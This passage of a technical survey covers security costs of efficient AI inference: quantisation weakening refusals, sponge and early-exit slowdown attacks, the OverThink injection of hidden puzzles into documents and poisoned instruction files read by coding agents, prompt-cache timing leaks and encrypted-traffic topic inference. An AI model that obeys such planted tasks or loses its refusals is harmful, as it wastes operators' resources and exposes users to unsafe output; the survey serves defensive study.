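Safety fine-tuning also makes a limited change to a finished model, so rounding might undo it in the same way. The evidence is much less consistent, and all of it comes from models with 13 billion weights or fewer.

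Early results were reassuring. Hong and colleagues tested three 13-billion-weight models on eight aspects of trustworthiness, including toxicity, privacy and ethics. At 8 bits, only one of 48 scores moved by more than 3 points, and that one improved by 20. They concluded that 4-bit models also keep the originals' trustworthiness, while 3-bit models clearly lose some. Pruning half the weights saves as much memory as 8-bit quantisation but did much more damage.

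Later evaluations measured refusals more directly. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared 45 compressed builds of six models with their originals. In nine builds, text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved, but refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. A quality check would have approved the worst case, a GPTQ build of Llama 3.2 1B.

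In *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) found a much smaller effect in eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights. Rounding to 4 bits raised harmful compliance by an average of 2.6 points. They also cite work by Prasad and Pal in which standard 4-bit rounding made little difference for most models, and the randomness setting used to generate replies mattered more.

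Kaya found that quantisation could raise or lower a model's compliance with harmful requests. When the test forced replies to begin with agreement, a 4-bit build of Qwen2.5-3B gave harmful content for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. On jailbreak prompts without a forced start, a 4-bit build of Llama 3.2 3B complied 34.8% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the original. The Llama build also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it was not simply safer. A third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change.

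### Why the results differ

Bit width explains part of the variation. At 8 bits, Kaya found no significant shift in any model, and Kadadekar found changes of less than 3 points when a language model judged the replies. Safety losses grow below 4 bits. In *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Llama 2 7B complied with 18.5% of harmful requests after one method quantised it to 4 bits, 28.6% at 3 bits and 40.1% at 2 bits.

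Among 4-bit builds, the effect on refusals also depends on the quantisation method. Using a language model as judge, Kadadekar found that the widely used Q4_K_M format changed refusals by less than 3 points in every model, while AWQ changed them by up to 57 points and GPTQ by up to 51. The 68-point fall for a GPTQ build comes from Kadadekar's separate, direct measure of refusals. Kaya also found no significant shift with Q4_K_M. But a method's name does not reliably predict its effect. On Kadadekar's direct measure, refusals of harmful requests fell by more than 20 points in both the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama 3.2 3B. In Kaya's tests, the AWQ build of that model barely changed and the GPTQ build complied 5 points less often. The two evaluations used different prompts and different software to make the builds.

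Kaya's main experiment tested whether the pattern of rounding errors matters or only their size. Rounding a weight matrix W to Q(W) introduces an error E = Q(W) − W, so W + E gives the rounded model. Kaya also built models from W plus shuffled or random errors of the same size, and from W + aE for several values of a. The shuffled and random errors shifted the two affected models in both directions, and the average shift was close to zero. The real error had a nearly proportional effect. Doubling it increased the shift, and reversing it (a = −1) moved the estimate in the opposite direction, though neither reversed result was statistically significant alone.

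The effect on refusals therefore seems to depend on exactly how a particular build rounds the weights, which the number of bits doesn't show. A capability check may also miss the effect. With half of the actual rounding error applied, Llama's predictions of ordinary text had barely changed, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points.

Calibration data can have a larger effect than rounding. Some methods train the model further on sample text instead of only measuring it on that text. Chen and colleagues found that one of these, QLoRA, raised Llama 2 7B's compliance with harmful requests from 0.3% to 42.3% at 4 bits, even with harmless training text. Compliance was 41.7% at 8 bits, so most of the damage probably came from the extra training. With text built from ten harmful examples, compliance rose to 85.3% at 4 bits.

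Chen and colleagues also report a compliance rate of 42.4% for AWQ, which does no extra training. That figure overstates the effect of rounding because they measured it with altered text-generation settings, under which the unrounded model already complied 25.1% of the time.

Finally, the way researchers detect refusals can create an apparent effect. Many evaluations look for stock phrases such as an apology. Suppose that the true refusal rate is π, and that a detector misses a share u of real refusals and wrongly flags a share v of other replies. The measured refusal rate is then

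$$R=(1-u)\,\pi+v\,(1-\pi).$$

If quantisation leaves u and v unchanged, the measured change is the true change multiplied by 1 − u − v. As Abbas and colleagues point out, a detector that does better than chance can then make an effect look smaller, but it cannot produce a false effect or reverse the direction of a real one. If quantisation changes u or v, the measured change can be false or reversed.

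If a model refuses half of all requests both before and after quantisation, but the detector finds 80% of the refusals before and 70% after because their wording has changed, the measured refusal rate falls by 5 points even though the true rate is the same. Abbas and colleagues found that their original detector missed refusals from one model family because it did not recognise a curly apostrophe. The corrected detector still recorded a 4.7-point drop in refusals, well above the 2.6-point rise in harmful compliance that they calculated with the help of human labels.

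### Testing the build that ships

An attacker can also prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once someone quantises it. Tests need to cover the exact build that users will run, because both malicious preparation and ordinary rounding can cause problems that tests of the original model miss.

Kaya recommends running the same prompts on the quantised build and the original model and comparing overall compliance rates, because individual answers are too unstable to show much. Even 8-bit rounding changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts in the forced-start test, without significantly changing the overall rate. An 8-bit build is therefore a useful control. The test should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a build that refuses everything would look safe.

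The build includes the serving software, which usually processes several requests in a batch. Abbas and colleagues found that with LLM.int8(), a common 8-bit method, a model's answer could depend on the other requests in its batch. In the six models they tested for this, rearranging the batches changed 57% to 119% as many answers as quantising the model did. A test that sends prompts one at a time may therefore miss some of the answers users see.

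Kadadekar proposes a first check that takes less work than fully testing every build. It measures how much the wording and length of refusals have changed. The check would have sent all ten of the most worrying builds for full testing and cleared 23 of the 45 builds. But Kadadekar set its thresholds on those same builds, so it would need recalibrating before anyone relied on it elsewhere.

### Repairs that account for both steps

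Several newer unlearning methods are designed to make the change survive rounding. Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, freeze the original weights and concentrate the change in small added matrices. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, update only the parts of the network most critical to forgetting, an idea similar to SURE's. *QUAIL* (2026) adds a margin to the training loss so that the model's outputs can shift somewhat before the forgotten material returns.

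Q-resafe restores refusals after quantisation. Chen and colleagues give the original and quantised models the same prompts, then train the quantised model to prefer the original's answers to its own. They change only the weights that matter most for safety, scoring each weight by its size multiplied by the gradient of the loss. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B quantised to 4 bits. Before quantisation, the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests.

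| Share of weights updated | Harmful requests it complied with | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | none |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |

Most of the benefit comes from training on preferred answers, and choosing the weights mainly saves time. On a model quantised with QLoRA, ordinary preference training took 3.8 GPU-hours to reach 2.4%, while Q-resafe took 1.2. The repair is less complete when the data contains harmful examples. In that case, Llama's compliance remained about 13 points above the original model's.

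For methods such as AWQ that involve no further training, Chen and colleagues keep the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and round only the others. In one test this reduced harmful compliance from 37.1% to 30.6%, close to the unrounded model's 29.8%. But if they kept their default share of 60% of the weights at 16 bits here too, the model would average 11.2 bits per weight and lose more than half of the memory saving.

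A company that ships a single build can easily spare the hour or so of computation that Q-resafe takes. But Q-resafe fixes only the build it is applied to, and a developer who publishes full-precision weights cannot control how other people round them. Before release, that developer has to make the safety training or unlearning robust to rounding. In measurements so far, doing this for unlearning has made the model noticeably less capable.

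## Fast inference that attackers can slow down or observe

Quantisation reduces the work for every input by about the same amount, but other savings depend on the input. A classifier can stop early when an image is easy, a server can reuse work it did for an earlier request, and a language model can generate less reasoning for a simple question. These methods reduce the average computation per request but make it vary from one request to the next. An attacker who controls the input can choose one that takes as long as possible, and an attacker who can only time the system may learn something about other people's inputs.

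### An invented example

Suppose that 80% of inputs leave a network after 2 ms and the other 20% take 10 ms. The mean is

$$0.8\times 2+0.2\times 10=3.6\text{ ms}.$$

An attacker who forces every input through the full model raises the average processing time from 3.6 ms to 10 ms per request, which makes the service 2.8 times slower. Most attackers control only part of the traffic, but that can be enough to overload a processor. A processor that receives 200 ordinary requests a second is busy for 720 ms of each second. Another 28 full-length requests a second use up the remaining 280 ms, and beyond that the queue keeps growing. The attacker would need 78 ordinary requests a second to have the same effect.

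The running time also shows whether the input was easy. If the network processes images of a doorway and empty scenes are easy, anyone who can time its outputs can tell when somebody is there. The operator can remove this signal by holding every output until 10 ms have passed, a form of constant-time operation, but users then wait as long as they would without the faster design.

Delaying a finished reply still uses less energy than running the rest of the network, but someone who can measure the chip's power use may see when it stopped computing. To hide that as well, the chip has to run the full computation every time, which eliminates the energy saving.

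### Inputs that use as much energy as possible

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of attack on neural networks. The attack keeps the input size fixed and searches for inputs that use the most time or energy. One version of the search needs the model's weights, while another needs only measurements of how the system responds.

The attack exploits two ways that systems save computation. First, many accelerator chips skip multiplications by zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros inside the network uses more energy. Second, language models split text into tokens (words or parts of words), and common words need fewer of them. The 16-letter word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens, but one typo makes it seven, and a 16-character string of letters and slashes can become 16. A translation model's computation depends on both the input and output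 tokens, so it can grow faster than either count.

On language models, these inputs often increased energy use and latency by a factor of 30. The effect on image classifiers was much weaker. Against Microsoft's Azure translation service, a 50-character input raised the response time from 1 ms to 6 seconds. Shumailov and colleagues assumed no limit on the number of requests. As a defence, they proposed planning for a model's worst-case energy use instead of its average, and limiting that worst case.

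An attacker can also act earlier, while the model is being trained. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, showed that someone who controls a few training updates can make a model use more energy on every input, which can cancel almost all the benefit of an accelerator chip. They found that cleaning the model afterwards may be too expensive for most users. A hardware team can therefore lose its energy savings because of a decision about who trains the model.

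The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) covers later attacks on language models, object detectors and networks that adapt their computation to the input. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) extends these attacks to spiking networks, which engineers often choose because they use little energy.

### The case for early exits

A network with early exits has small extra classifiers at several points along its length. Each one assigns a probability to every class. If exit i gives class j the probability p_ij, its uncertainty is the entropy

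$$H_i=-\sum_j p_{ij}\log p_{ij},$$

which is low when one class has almost all the probability. The network stops at the first exit where the entropy falls below a set threshold.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Triple Wins*, claim that this design can improve accuracy, robustness and efficiency together. They train every exit adversarially, adding up the losses on ordinary and altered images. A ResNet-38 classifier trained only against attacks on its final exit had a worst-case robust accuracy of 5.6%, because attackers could target a weaker exit. They got the best results by finding the most damaging change for each exit separately, then training on whichever of these did the most damage across all exits.

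The table compares networks trained this way with adversarially trained networks that have no early exits. ResNet-38 and MobileNetV2 classified CIFAR-10 photographs, and the small network classified MNIST digits.

| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Operations per image (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-38 | 83.6% | 42.3% | 79.4 |
| ResNet-38 with exits | 83.8% | 43.3% | 57.8 |
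| MobileNetV2 | 84.4% | 46.9% | 86.9 |
| MobileNetV2 with exits | 84.9% | 47.0% | 60.8 |
| Small network | 99.5% | 96.3% | 9.3 |
| Small network with exits | 99.5% | 96.4% | 6.1 |

The efficiency gains of 27%, 30% and 34% are substantial, but only the small network supports the paper's headline claim of more than 30%. Accuracy and robustness improve by at most about a percentage point, so a fairer claim is that early exits save computation without making the network less accurate or less robust.

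However, the exits cut ResNet-38's computation by only 27% after the strongest adversarial training, compared with 63% without adversarial training. Hu and colleagues find this reasonable because a better-defended network processes an image through more layers before it makes a confident prediction. Their ResNet-38 performed about as well as ATMC, which compresses a network during adversarial training and had a robust accuracy of 43.0% with almost the same amount of computation.

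These savings are averages over a test set. An image that no early exit accepts still goes through the whole network and the extra classifiers, which add less than 2%. Hu and colleagues tested only attacks that try to cause wrong answers.

### Making every image take the long way

Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020), in *A Panda?*, tested attacks on the speed itself. Standard adversarial examples rarely slow down a network with early exits, and can even speed it up, because they make the network confidently wrong and it stops early. To slow it down, an attacker has to make every exit unsure. With m classes, the attacker looks for a small change δ that minimises

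$$-\sum_i\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log p_{ij}(x+\delta),$$

which is lowest when every exit gives every class the same probability.

Efficacy measures how well a network uses its exits. A score of 0 means every image goes through the whole network, and a score near 1 means most images stop very early. On CIFAR-10, the attack reduced the efficacy of a VGG-16 network from 0.77 to 0.01. It also reduced accuracy from 88% to 13%, which an operator would probably notice. A modified version kept accuracy at 81% with an efficacy of 0.02, so users would see mostly correct answers while the operator paid for the extra computation.

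The damage can be greater when a small device runs the first part of a network and a cloud server runs the rest. In one such setup, the device normally sent only 5% of CIFAR-10 images to the cloud, and the average delay was 0.5 ms. Under attack it sent 96%, and the delay rose to about 11 ms. Early exits saved less time on a harder set of images, so the attack added less delay there. The device already sent 67% of those images to the cloud before the attack, and the delay rose from 7.4 ms to 11 ms.

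An attacker needs about 2 ms on a powerful graphics card to make a separate change for each image. A single change reused for every image avoids this work but is much less effective, lowering VGG-16's efficacy only to 0.62.

Hong and colleagues then tested adversarial training modelled on the Triple Wins method. The last column below shows accuracy under an attack designed to cause errors at all exits at once.

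| Training | Efficacy on ordinary images | Efficacy under slowdown attack | Accuracy under attack on all exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 0.77 | 0.01 | 10% |
| Against the average over exits | 0.53 | 0.32 | 35% |
| Against the worst single-exit attack | 0.57 | 0.32 | 30% |
| On slowdown examples only | 0.74 | 0.44 | 14% |
| On slowdown and standard examples | 0.61 | 0.33 | 23% |

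Adversarial training helps a network with an efficacy of 0.32 still save some computation under attack, while the undefended network saves almost none. But it also lowers efficacy on ordinary images, so requests take more computation even when there is no attack. It also cut accuracy on ordinary images from 89% to about 72%.

Training on slowdown examples alone avoided most of the loss in efficiency but gave little protection against wrong answers. Training on both kinds of example did not combine the advantages, so in these experiments training alone could not fully protect against both attacks. Hong and colleagues suggest that the serving software could flag users whose inputs pass the early exits unusually often. This would catch an attacker who keeps using one account more easily than one who spreads requests over many.

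### Reasoning models

Reasoning models are language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The number of steps varies with the question, and the service often hides them from the user. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh et al., 2025) showed that an attacker can make these models write many more steps without changing the answer. The attacker hides an unrelated but laborious puzzle in a web page or document that the model will read. When a user asks an ordinary question, the model also works through the puzzle, but its reply looks normal. If the user has a fixed-price subscription, the company that runs the application pays for the extra computation.

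The puzzle raised the average number of reasoning tokens used by OpenAI's o1 from 570 to 7,150 on one set of questions (13 times as many) and from 160 to 7,440 on another (46 times). The second ratio is larger mainly because those questions normally need little reasoning. The absolute increase, about 7,000 tokens on both sets, is more useful for estimating the cost. Accuracy did not fall on either set.

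The attack also works on coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and run software. Poisoned instruction files made OpenCode use 12.7 times as many reasoning tokens, Codex 4.3 times and Claude Code 2.8 times. All of them still passed their tests. Codex's average output rose from about 2,700 to 9,900 tokens, while its reasoning rose only from 186 to 795, because it wrote extra files to solve the puzzle. A limit on reasoning tokens alone would miss most of the added tokens.

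Newer models were not more resistant. In the paper's 2026 revision, Claude Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More capable models may use more reasoning tokens on any puzzle they find.

Three commercial or open-source filters for malicious prompts failed to flag the attack, which contains nothing harmful. Kumar and colleagues also tried having another model remove irrelevant text before the reasoning model saw it. When the attacker had woven the puzzle into the document, this stopped the extra reasoning but roughly halved accuracy, because it also removed text the model needed. When the puzzle was pasted in without regard to the document, the extra reasoning continued and accuracy fell to zero. Having a model paraphrase the document worked better. Reasoning was half the normal amount for a pasted puzzle and 1.5 times normal for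 a woven one, but accuracy dropped from 60% to 50% and 40% respectively. Both defences need a second model to process the whole document, even when there is no attack.

A limit on the number of tokens has no such running cost. If o1 were limited to 2,000 reasoning tokens, the attack could increase its reasoning on the first set of questions by a factor of at most about 3.5. But a model that reaches the limit while still working on the puzzle may return nothing useful, so the attack would deny the user an answer instead of making it expensive. A low limit also cuts off reasoning on legitimate questions. The murder mysteries in the same tests needed 1,300 tokens on average without any attack, and some presumably needed far more.

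An application could instead set the limit for each request. Kumar and colleagues warn that the poisoned document might then cause the system to allow more effort. They suggest estimating the required effort from the user's question alone, which the attacker does not control. The application could also monitor the reasoning for signs of a hidden task, though safety checks that run alongside a model can also vary in how much computation they use.

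Work on these attacks has continued in 2026. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) describes an attack on reasoning models whose weights the attacker cannot see, and cites earlier findings that such models can repeat the same reasoning when a question lacks a necessary fact. Some overthinking therefore happens without an attacker, and a limit would help with that too. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) applies the idea to robots that read text in their surroundings. A robot's late answer can be dangerous even if it is correct. According to that paper, signs of an unusually long answer appear within the first 32 tokens. Designers might use these signs to stop the model early and switch to a simpler controller, although an attacker who knew about the check would try to avoid triggering it.

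### What a shared cache reveals

A language model processes a prompt by computing a set of intermediate values for each token. In the usual design, these values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts begin with the same text, the server can store the values for that text and reuse them. This technique, called prompt caching, saves computation and shortens the wait for the first word of the answer.

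If the server shares its cache among customers, a fast response to a prompt suggests that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether real services leaked information this way. They sent prompts of 5,000 random letters from one account, then prompts with the same first 95% from another. Using random letters made it practically impossible for a stranger to have sent the same text. They also sent entirely new prompts for comparison.

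They collected 250 response times of each kind and compared the two distributions with the statistic

$$D=\max_t\big[F_{\text{repeat}}(t)-F_{\text{new}}(t)\big],$$

where F(t) is the share of responses that arrived within time t. Without caching, the two distributions are the same and D should be small. They reported caching only when a difference that large had less than about a one in 100 million chance of arising without it, with stricter limits when they ran several tests.

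In September and October 2024, Gu and colleagues found caching at 8 of 17 providers, 7 of which shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. After the researchers told the providers, at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or documenting their policies. OpenAI, for example, fixed the shared cache for one of its embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers.

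To exploit this leak, an attacker has to guess the beginning of a prompt and test the guess, and the test works poorly for short prompts. Gu and colleagues could not recover unknown prompts one token at a time. Each guess also puts the attacker's own text in the cache, so repeating a measurement may only detect the previous attempt. The risk is greater when a prompt follows a known template with a few private details, because the attacker has far fewer possibilities to try.

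Gu and colleagues also used timing to infer the type of architecture behind OpenAI's embedding model, which OpenAI had not published. The model responded faster to prompts that shared only their beginning with an earlier prompt, which is possible only if it processes each token without using later ones. Separate caches for each customer would not have hidden the architecture.

### Reading the topic from encrypted traffic

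Speculative decoding speeds up the writing of an answer. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. It accepts the draft up to the first mistake and then adds one token of its own. If the draft has k tokens and the large model accepts each with probability a, independently of the others, one pass produces on average

$$\frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}$$

tokens. With k = 4, predictable text with a = 0.9 gives 4.1 tokens per pass, while harder text with a = 0.5 gives 1.9. The pace of the reply therefore shows how predictable it is. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, describe work by Carlini and Nasr that used such differences to tell prompts apart and sometimes to recover sensitive information.

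McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft used a more general signal. Chat services usually send an answer in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words, but each encrypted piece is as long as its text plus a constant. An internet provider, a government or someone on the same wireless network can record the sizes and times of these pieces without breaking the encryption.

They sent 28 models 100 phrasings of a question about whether money laundering is legal, 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the traffic and tested them on phrasings left out of training. For 17 of the models, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of target conversations found). The best scores were lower for Google's Gemini models (82%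 to 84%) and Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%), possibly because those services send more tokens at once.

McDonald and Bar Or also estimated how the attack would perform if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target topic. For 17 models, they project 100% precision while finding 5% to 20% of the target conversations. The data are too limited to establish this. Even if a classifier made no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3/11,716, or about 0.026%, at the 95% confidence level. That would mean 2.6 false alarms among 10,000 unrelated conversations. An observer who found 10% of target conversations would catch an average of 0.1 among them, so only about 4% of the alarms would be correct. The experiment clearly shows that the traffic leaks information about the topic, but mass surveillance would be harder than the projection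 suggests, though an observer with more training data could build a better classifier.

Padding the pieces with random extra data, sending tokens in batches, and adding dummy packets each reduced the leak without removing it. McDonald and Bar Or reported the problem to the providers and worked with them on initial countermeasures.

### What the defences cost

Most of the costs below follow from how the defences work, and few have been measured.

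| Defence | Protects against | Effect on latency | Effect on energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on computation | Very long runs | Shorter waits, but some hard requests fail | Less use under attack |
| Separate cache for each user | Leaks between users | Slower start when text is new to that user | More repeated work |
| Sharing only public text | Leaks of private text | Small | Small |
| Delayed cache hits | Timing leaks from the cache | No benefit from the cache | Saving remains |
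| Padding | Leaks from packet sizes | Small | Small, for the extra data |
| Sending tokens in batches | Some leaks from size and timing | Text appears later and in bursts | Small |
| Equal response times | Leaks from response time | Every request waits for the slowest | Saving remains if the server stops early |

Gu and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each user and expect this to keep many of the benefits of caching, because two users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. How much of the benefit remains depends on the application. In a hypothetical example, a company's chatbot puts the same 2,000 tokens of instructions before every question, and each user asks one question of 200 tokens. A shared cache lets the server process only the 200 new tokens. With separate caches, it must process all 2,200, or 11 times as many.

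Selective sharing keeps most of that saving. The server shares the stored instructions, which are the same for everyone, and keeps each user's own text in a private cache. But someone has to correctly mark where the public text ends. If the software inserts a user's name into the instructions, sharing them could reveal who has been using the service.

Padding and batching both happen in the serving software, but they affect users differently. If a model writes 50 tokens a second, batches of ten delay the first words by about 0.2 seconds, which most readers would hardly notice. A voice assistant or a program that acts on each word might need the words sooner. Padding avoids that delay but leaves the timing visible. An operator who uses speculative decoding could hide the timing differences by sending tokens at a steady pace, but the pace would have to be slow enough for difficult text. Readers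 would then lose much of the speedup, although the operator would still save computation.

A limit on computation can also shorten the delay needed to hide response times. If the network in the first example had to answer within 6 ms, using its best guess so far, the mean would fall to 2.8 ms and an attacker could slow it down by a factor of only 2.1. Making every reply take the same time would then mean waiting 6 ms instead of 10. However, the network would answer difficult inputs less accurately and might be less robust. Hu and colleagues found that their best-defended networks tended to use the full computation more often on adversarial examples, so a strict time limit could stop the network early on the images that most require the extra computation.

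## Hiding part of a model in protected hardware

The owner of a phone or car that runs a model can learn far more about it than someone who can only time it or watch its traffic, because the weights are in the device's memory. Anyone who reads them has a free copy of the model and can mount stronger attacks on it. Protected hardware can keep the weights secret, but it is slow, so designers often protect only part of the model.

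### What the hardware protects

A trusted execution environment (TEE) hides its contents even from the operating system and anyone with administrator rights. It also offers attestation, in which the hardware signs a description of the software it has loaded. A company can check that signature before sending its model to a device. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to one of these technologies, points out that attestation proves which code was loaded but not that the code is correct.

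On phones and PCs, the TEE usually belongs to the main processor, but large neural networks run best on a graphics processor. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) and its extended version, *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), measured the resulting slowdown on a desktop computer with SGX, Intel's TEE. The VGG-16 classifier processed 103 images a second on an unprotected graphics card, 11 on the main processor, and 1.6 when the whole network ran inside the TEE. Giving up the graphics card made it about nine times slower, and the TEE's limited memory and processor cores made it another seven times slower.

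### Five partitions and one attack

The usual compromise is to put the most sensitive part of the network in the TEE and run the rest on the graphics processor. The aim is for the exposed part to be no more useful to a thief than the model's answers. Even full protection can't do better than that, because a thief can always send in images and train a copy on the answers. (Watermarks, which help an owner recognise a copy, are a separate response to theft.)

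Zhang and colleagues tested five partition schemes against an attacker who starts from a public model. Companies often build a model by training a public one further on their own data, and an attacker can download the same public model. The attacker copies the exposed weights into it, leaves the public weights wherever the TEE hides the real ones, and trains the result on the victim's answers to a few queries. In the tests, the number of queries was less than 1% of the size of the training data.

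The table shows results for a ResNet-18 classifier. A membership guess is a guess about whether an image was in the training data, and random guessing would be right half the time.

| What the TEE hides | Copy's accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Copy's accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Correct membership guesses, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.9% | 81.6% | 82.8% |
| Last row of units (DarkneTZ) | 87.6% | 70.1% | 81.1% |
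| First four rows (Serdab) | 93.9% | 78.0% | 82.9% |
| Largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 89.9% | 74.8% | 67.6% |
| Random 20% of rows (SOTER) | 92.6% | 79.3% | 76.3% |
| Non-linear operations, with the other weights scrambled (ShadowNet) | 91.6% | 78.5% | 83.7% |
| Private pieces (TEESlice, described below) | 31.4% | 10.9% | 50.0% |
| Everything | 19.9% | 15.4% | 50.0% |

Under all five earlier schemes, the attacker obtained a copy almost as good as the original. The attacker facing full protection also had the public model but reached only 19.9% on CIFAR-10, so the exposed weights explain the better copies. The public model helps the attacker estimate the hidden weights. Further training probably changes most weights only modestly, so the public version of a hidden row is a good first guess.

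Scrambling the exposed weights did not help much either. Zhang and colleagues recovered 95% of ShadowNet's scrambled weights by comparing them with the public model. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes later attacks that also match scrambled weights against public ones, and proposes two new scrambling methods to stop them.

### Why hiding more is not a simple fix

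A designer could keep the same scheme and move more of the network into the TEE. Zhang and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_C\;F(C)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |R(C)-R_{\text{full}}|<\Delta.$$

C is the partition, F is the share of the computation inside the TEE, and R is the attack's success rate. The partition must bring R within Δ of R_full, the attack's success rate against full protection.

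To resist theft this well, the four schemes with an adjustable size needed an average of 82% to 95% of the computation inside the TEE, which leaves little reason to partition the model. The amount also varied unpredictably. When the TEE protected the last layers of AlexNet, it had to hold 39% of the computation for the STL10 image dataset and all of it for CIFAR-10. A designer would have to search for the right amount again for every model and dataset.

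Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to choosing what to hide only after training. Training on private data changes weights throughout the network, so by then private information is spread across the whole model.

### Deciding the partition before training

TEESlice starts with a public model and keeps its weights fixed. It adds small private pieces that connect nearby layers of the public model, each about one-eighteenth the size of the layer it feeds into, and trains only these pieces on the private data. Training also adjusts an importance score for each piece. TEESlice then repeatedly removes the lowest-scoring pieces and retrains the rest, as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the original model's.

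The private pieces run in the TEE and most of the public model runs on the graphics processor. But the values that pass between them depend on the private pieces, so the TEE has to hide those values too. It adds a random mask r to each value h before sending it out. If W is the public weight matrix, the TEE can remove the mask from the answer because

$$W(h+r)-Wr=Wh.$$

For example, suppose the value is 5, the mask is 90 and the weight is 3. The graphics processor receives 95 and returns 285. The TEE subtracts 90 × 3 = 270, which it has already calculated, and gets 15. The real system does this arithmetic modulo a large prime, so the masked value reveals nothing about the original. The TEE can also check the answers using a random vector s, since s·(Wh) equals (Wᵀs)·h and it can calculate Wᵀs in advance.

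Masking works only for linear operations, so the public model's non-linear ones, such as replacing negative values with zero, also have to run in the TEE. They account for only about 1.5% of a network's computation.

### Protection, accuracy and speed

Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, stolen copies of TEESlice models were on average 1.23 times as accurate as stolen copies of fully protected models. For the earlier schemes, the ratio was between 3.8 and 4.3. Attackers who tried to guess whether a record was in a TEESlice model's training data did no better than chance. Attackers who made up to 30,000 queries to steal a model did no better against TEESlice than against full protection.

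The models lost little accuracy on average, but ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 79.9% to 76.8%, a larger loss than the pruning rule was meant to allow.

On average, TEESlice ran only about 5% of the computation in the trusted execution environment (TEE), which is the basis for the claim that it has a tenth of the overhead of earlier schemes. The speeds, in CIFAR-10 images per second, are more useful for planning a product.

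| Original network | Everything in the TEE | TEESlice | Unprotected graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 6.6 | 44.7 | 495.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.7 | 63.8 | 288.6 |
| VGG-16 | 1.6 | 72.8 | 103.1 |

All three TEESlice versions are fast enough for real-time use, which Zhang and colleagues define as 30 images a second. But all three use ResNet-18 as their public model, so the 47-fold speedup for VGG-16 comes partly from replacing a slow network with a faster one. The fairest comparison is for ResNet-18, where TEESlice was eight times faster than full protection but 4.5 times slower than no protection. A better graphics card would hardly help, because the card accounts for only 3% of the running time. The private pieces take 40%, moving data takes 36% and the non-linear operations take 21%.

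These times exclude preparing the masks. Each mask is safe for only one input, and calculating Wr for a new mask takes as much arithmetic as the linear operation it hides. Li and colleagues suggest doing this in advance, either in the TEE or on the model provider's computers. The user then doesn't have to wait for it, but a battery-powered device would still use energy to calculate or download the results. Reusing masks would save energy but weaken the protection, because subtracting two values hidden by the same mask reveals the difference between the original values. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) concerns weaknesses in schemes of this general type.

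Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder to split. Their attention step multiplies two values that both depend on the input:

$$(x+r)(y+t)=xy+xt+ry+rt.$$

The TEE can calculate only rt in advance, and removing the two middle terms takes more work than calculating xy directly. Li and colleagues therefore train the model to replace some attention steps with a simpler version that masks can hide. In vision transformers, the private pieces needed about 0.09% of the computation and accuracy barely changed, but these tests did not include attacks or measure running time. In a separate test on BART, a small language model, attackers' copies of the model were no better than under full protection.

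### Designing a network for encryption

Cryptography can keep both the user's data and the provider's model private without special hardware, but non-linear operations account for most of the overhead. In *Crypto-Oriented Neural Architecture Design*, Shafran, Segev and colleagues (2019) describe a small convolution (a linear operation) that takes 2 rounds of communication and 0.58 MB of data, followed by a non-linear step that takes 10 rounds and 9.5 MB. They redesigned three image classifiers to use fewer non-linear steps, removing some entirely and applying others to only half of the values. For MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10, this reduced the data sent from 1,926 MB to 404 MB and the running time from 41 to 17 seconds, while accuracy fell from 94.5% to 93.4%. The same changes would save little time on an ordinary processor, so the best architecture depends on how the provider plans to protect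 the model.

### Protected graphics processors

Some data-centre graphics processors now have a confidential computing mode, which extends the TEE to the graphics processor and encrypts the data travelling to it. A whole language model can then run inside the TEE at close to its normal speed.

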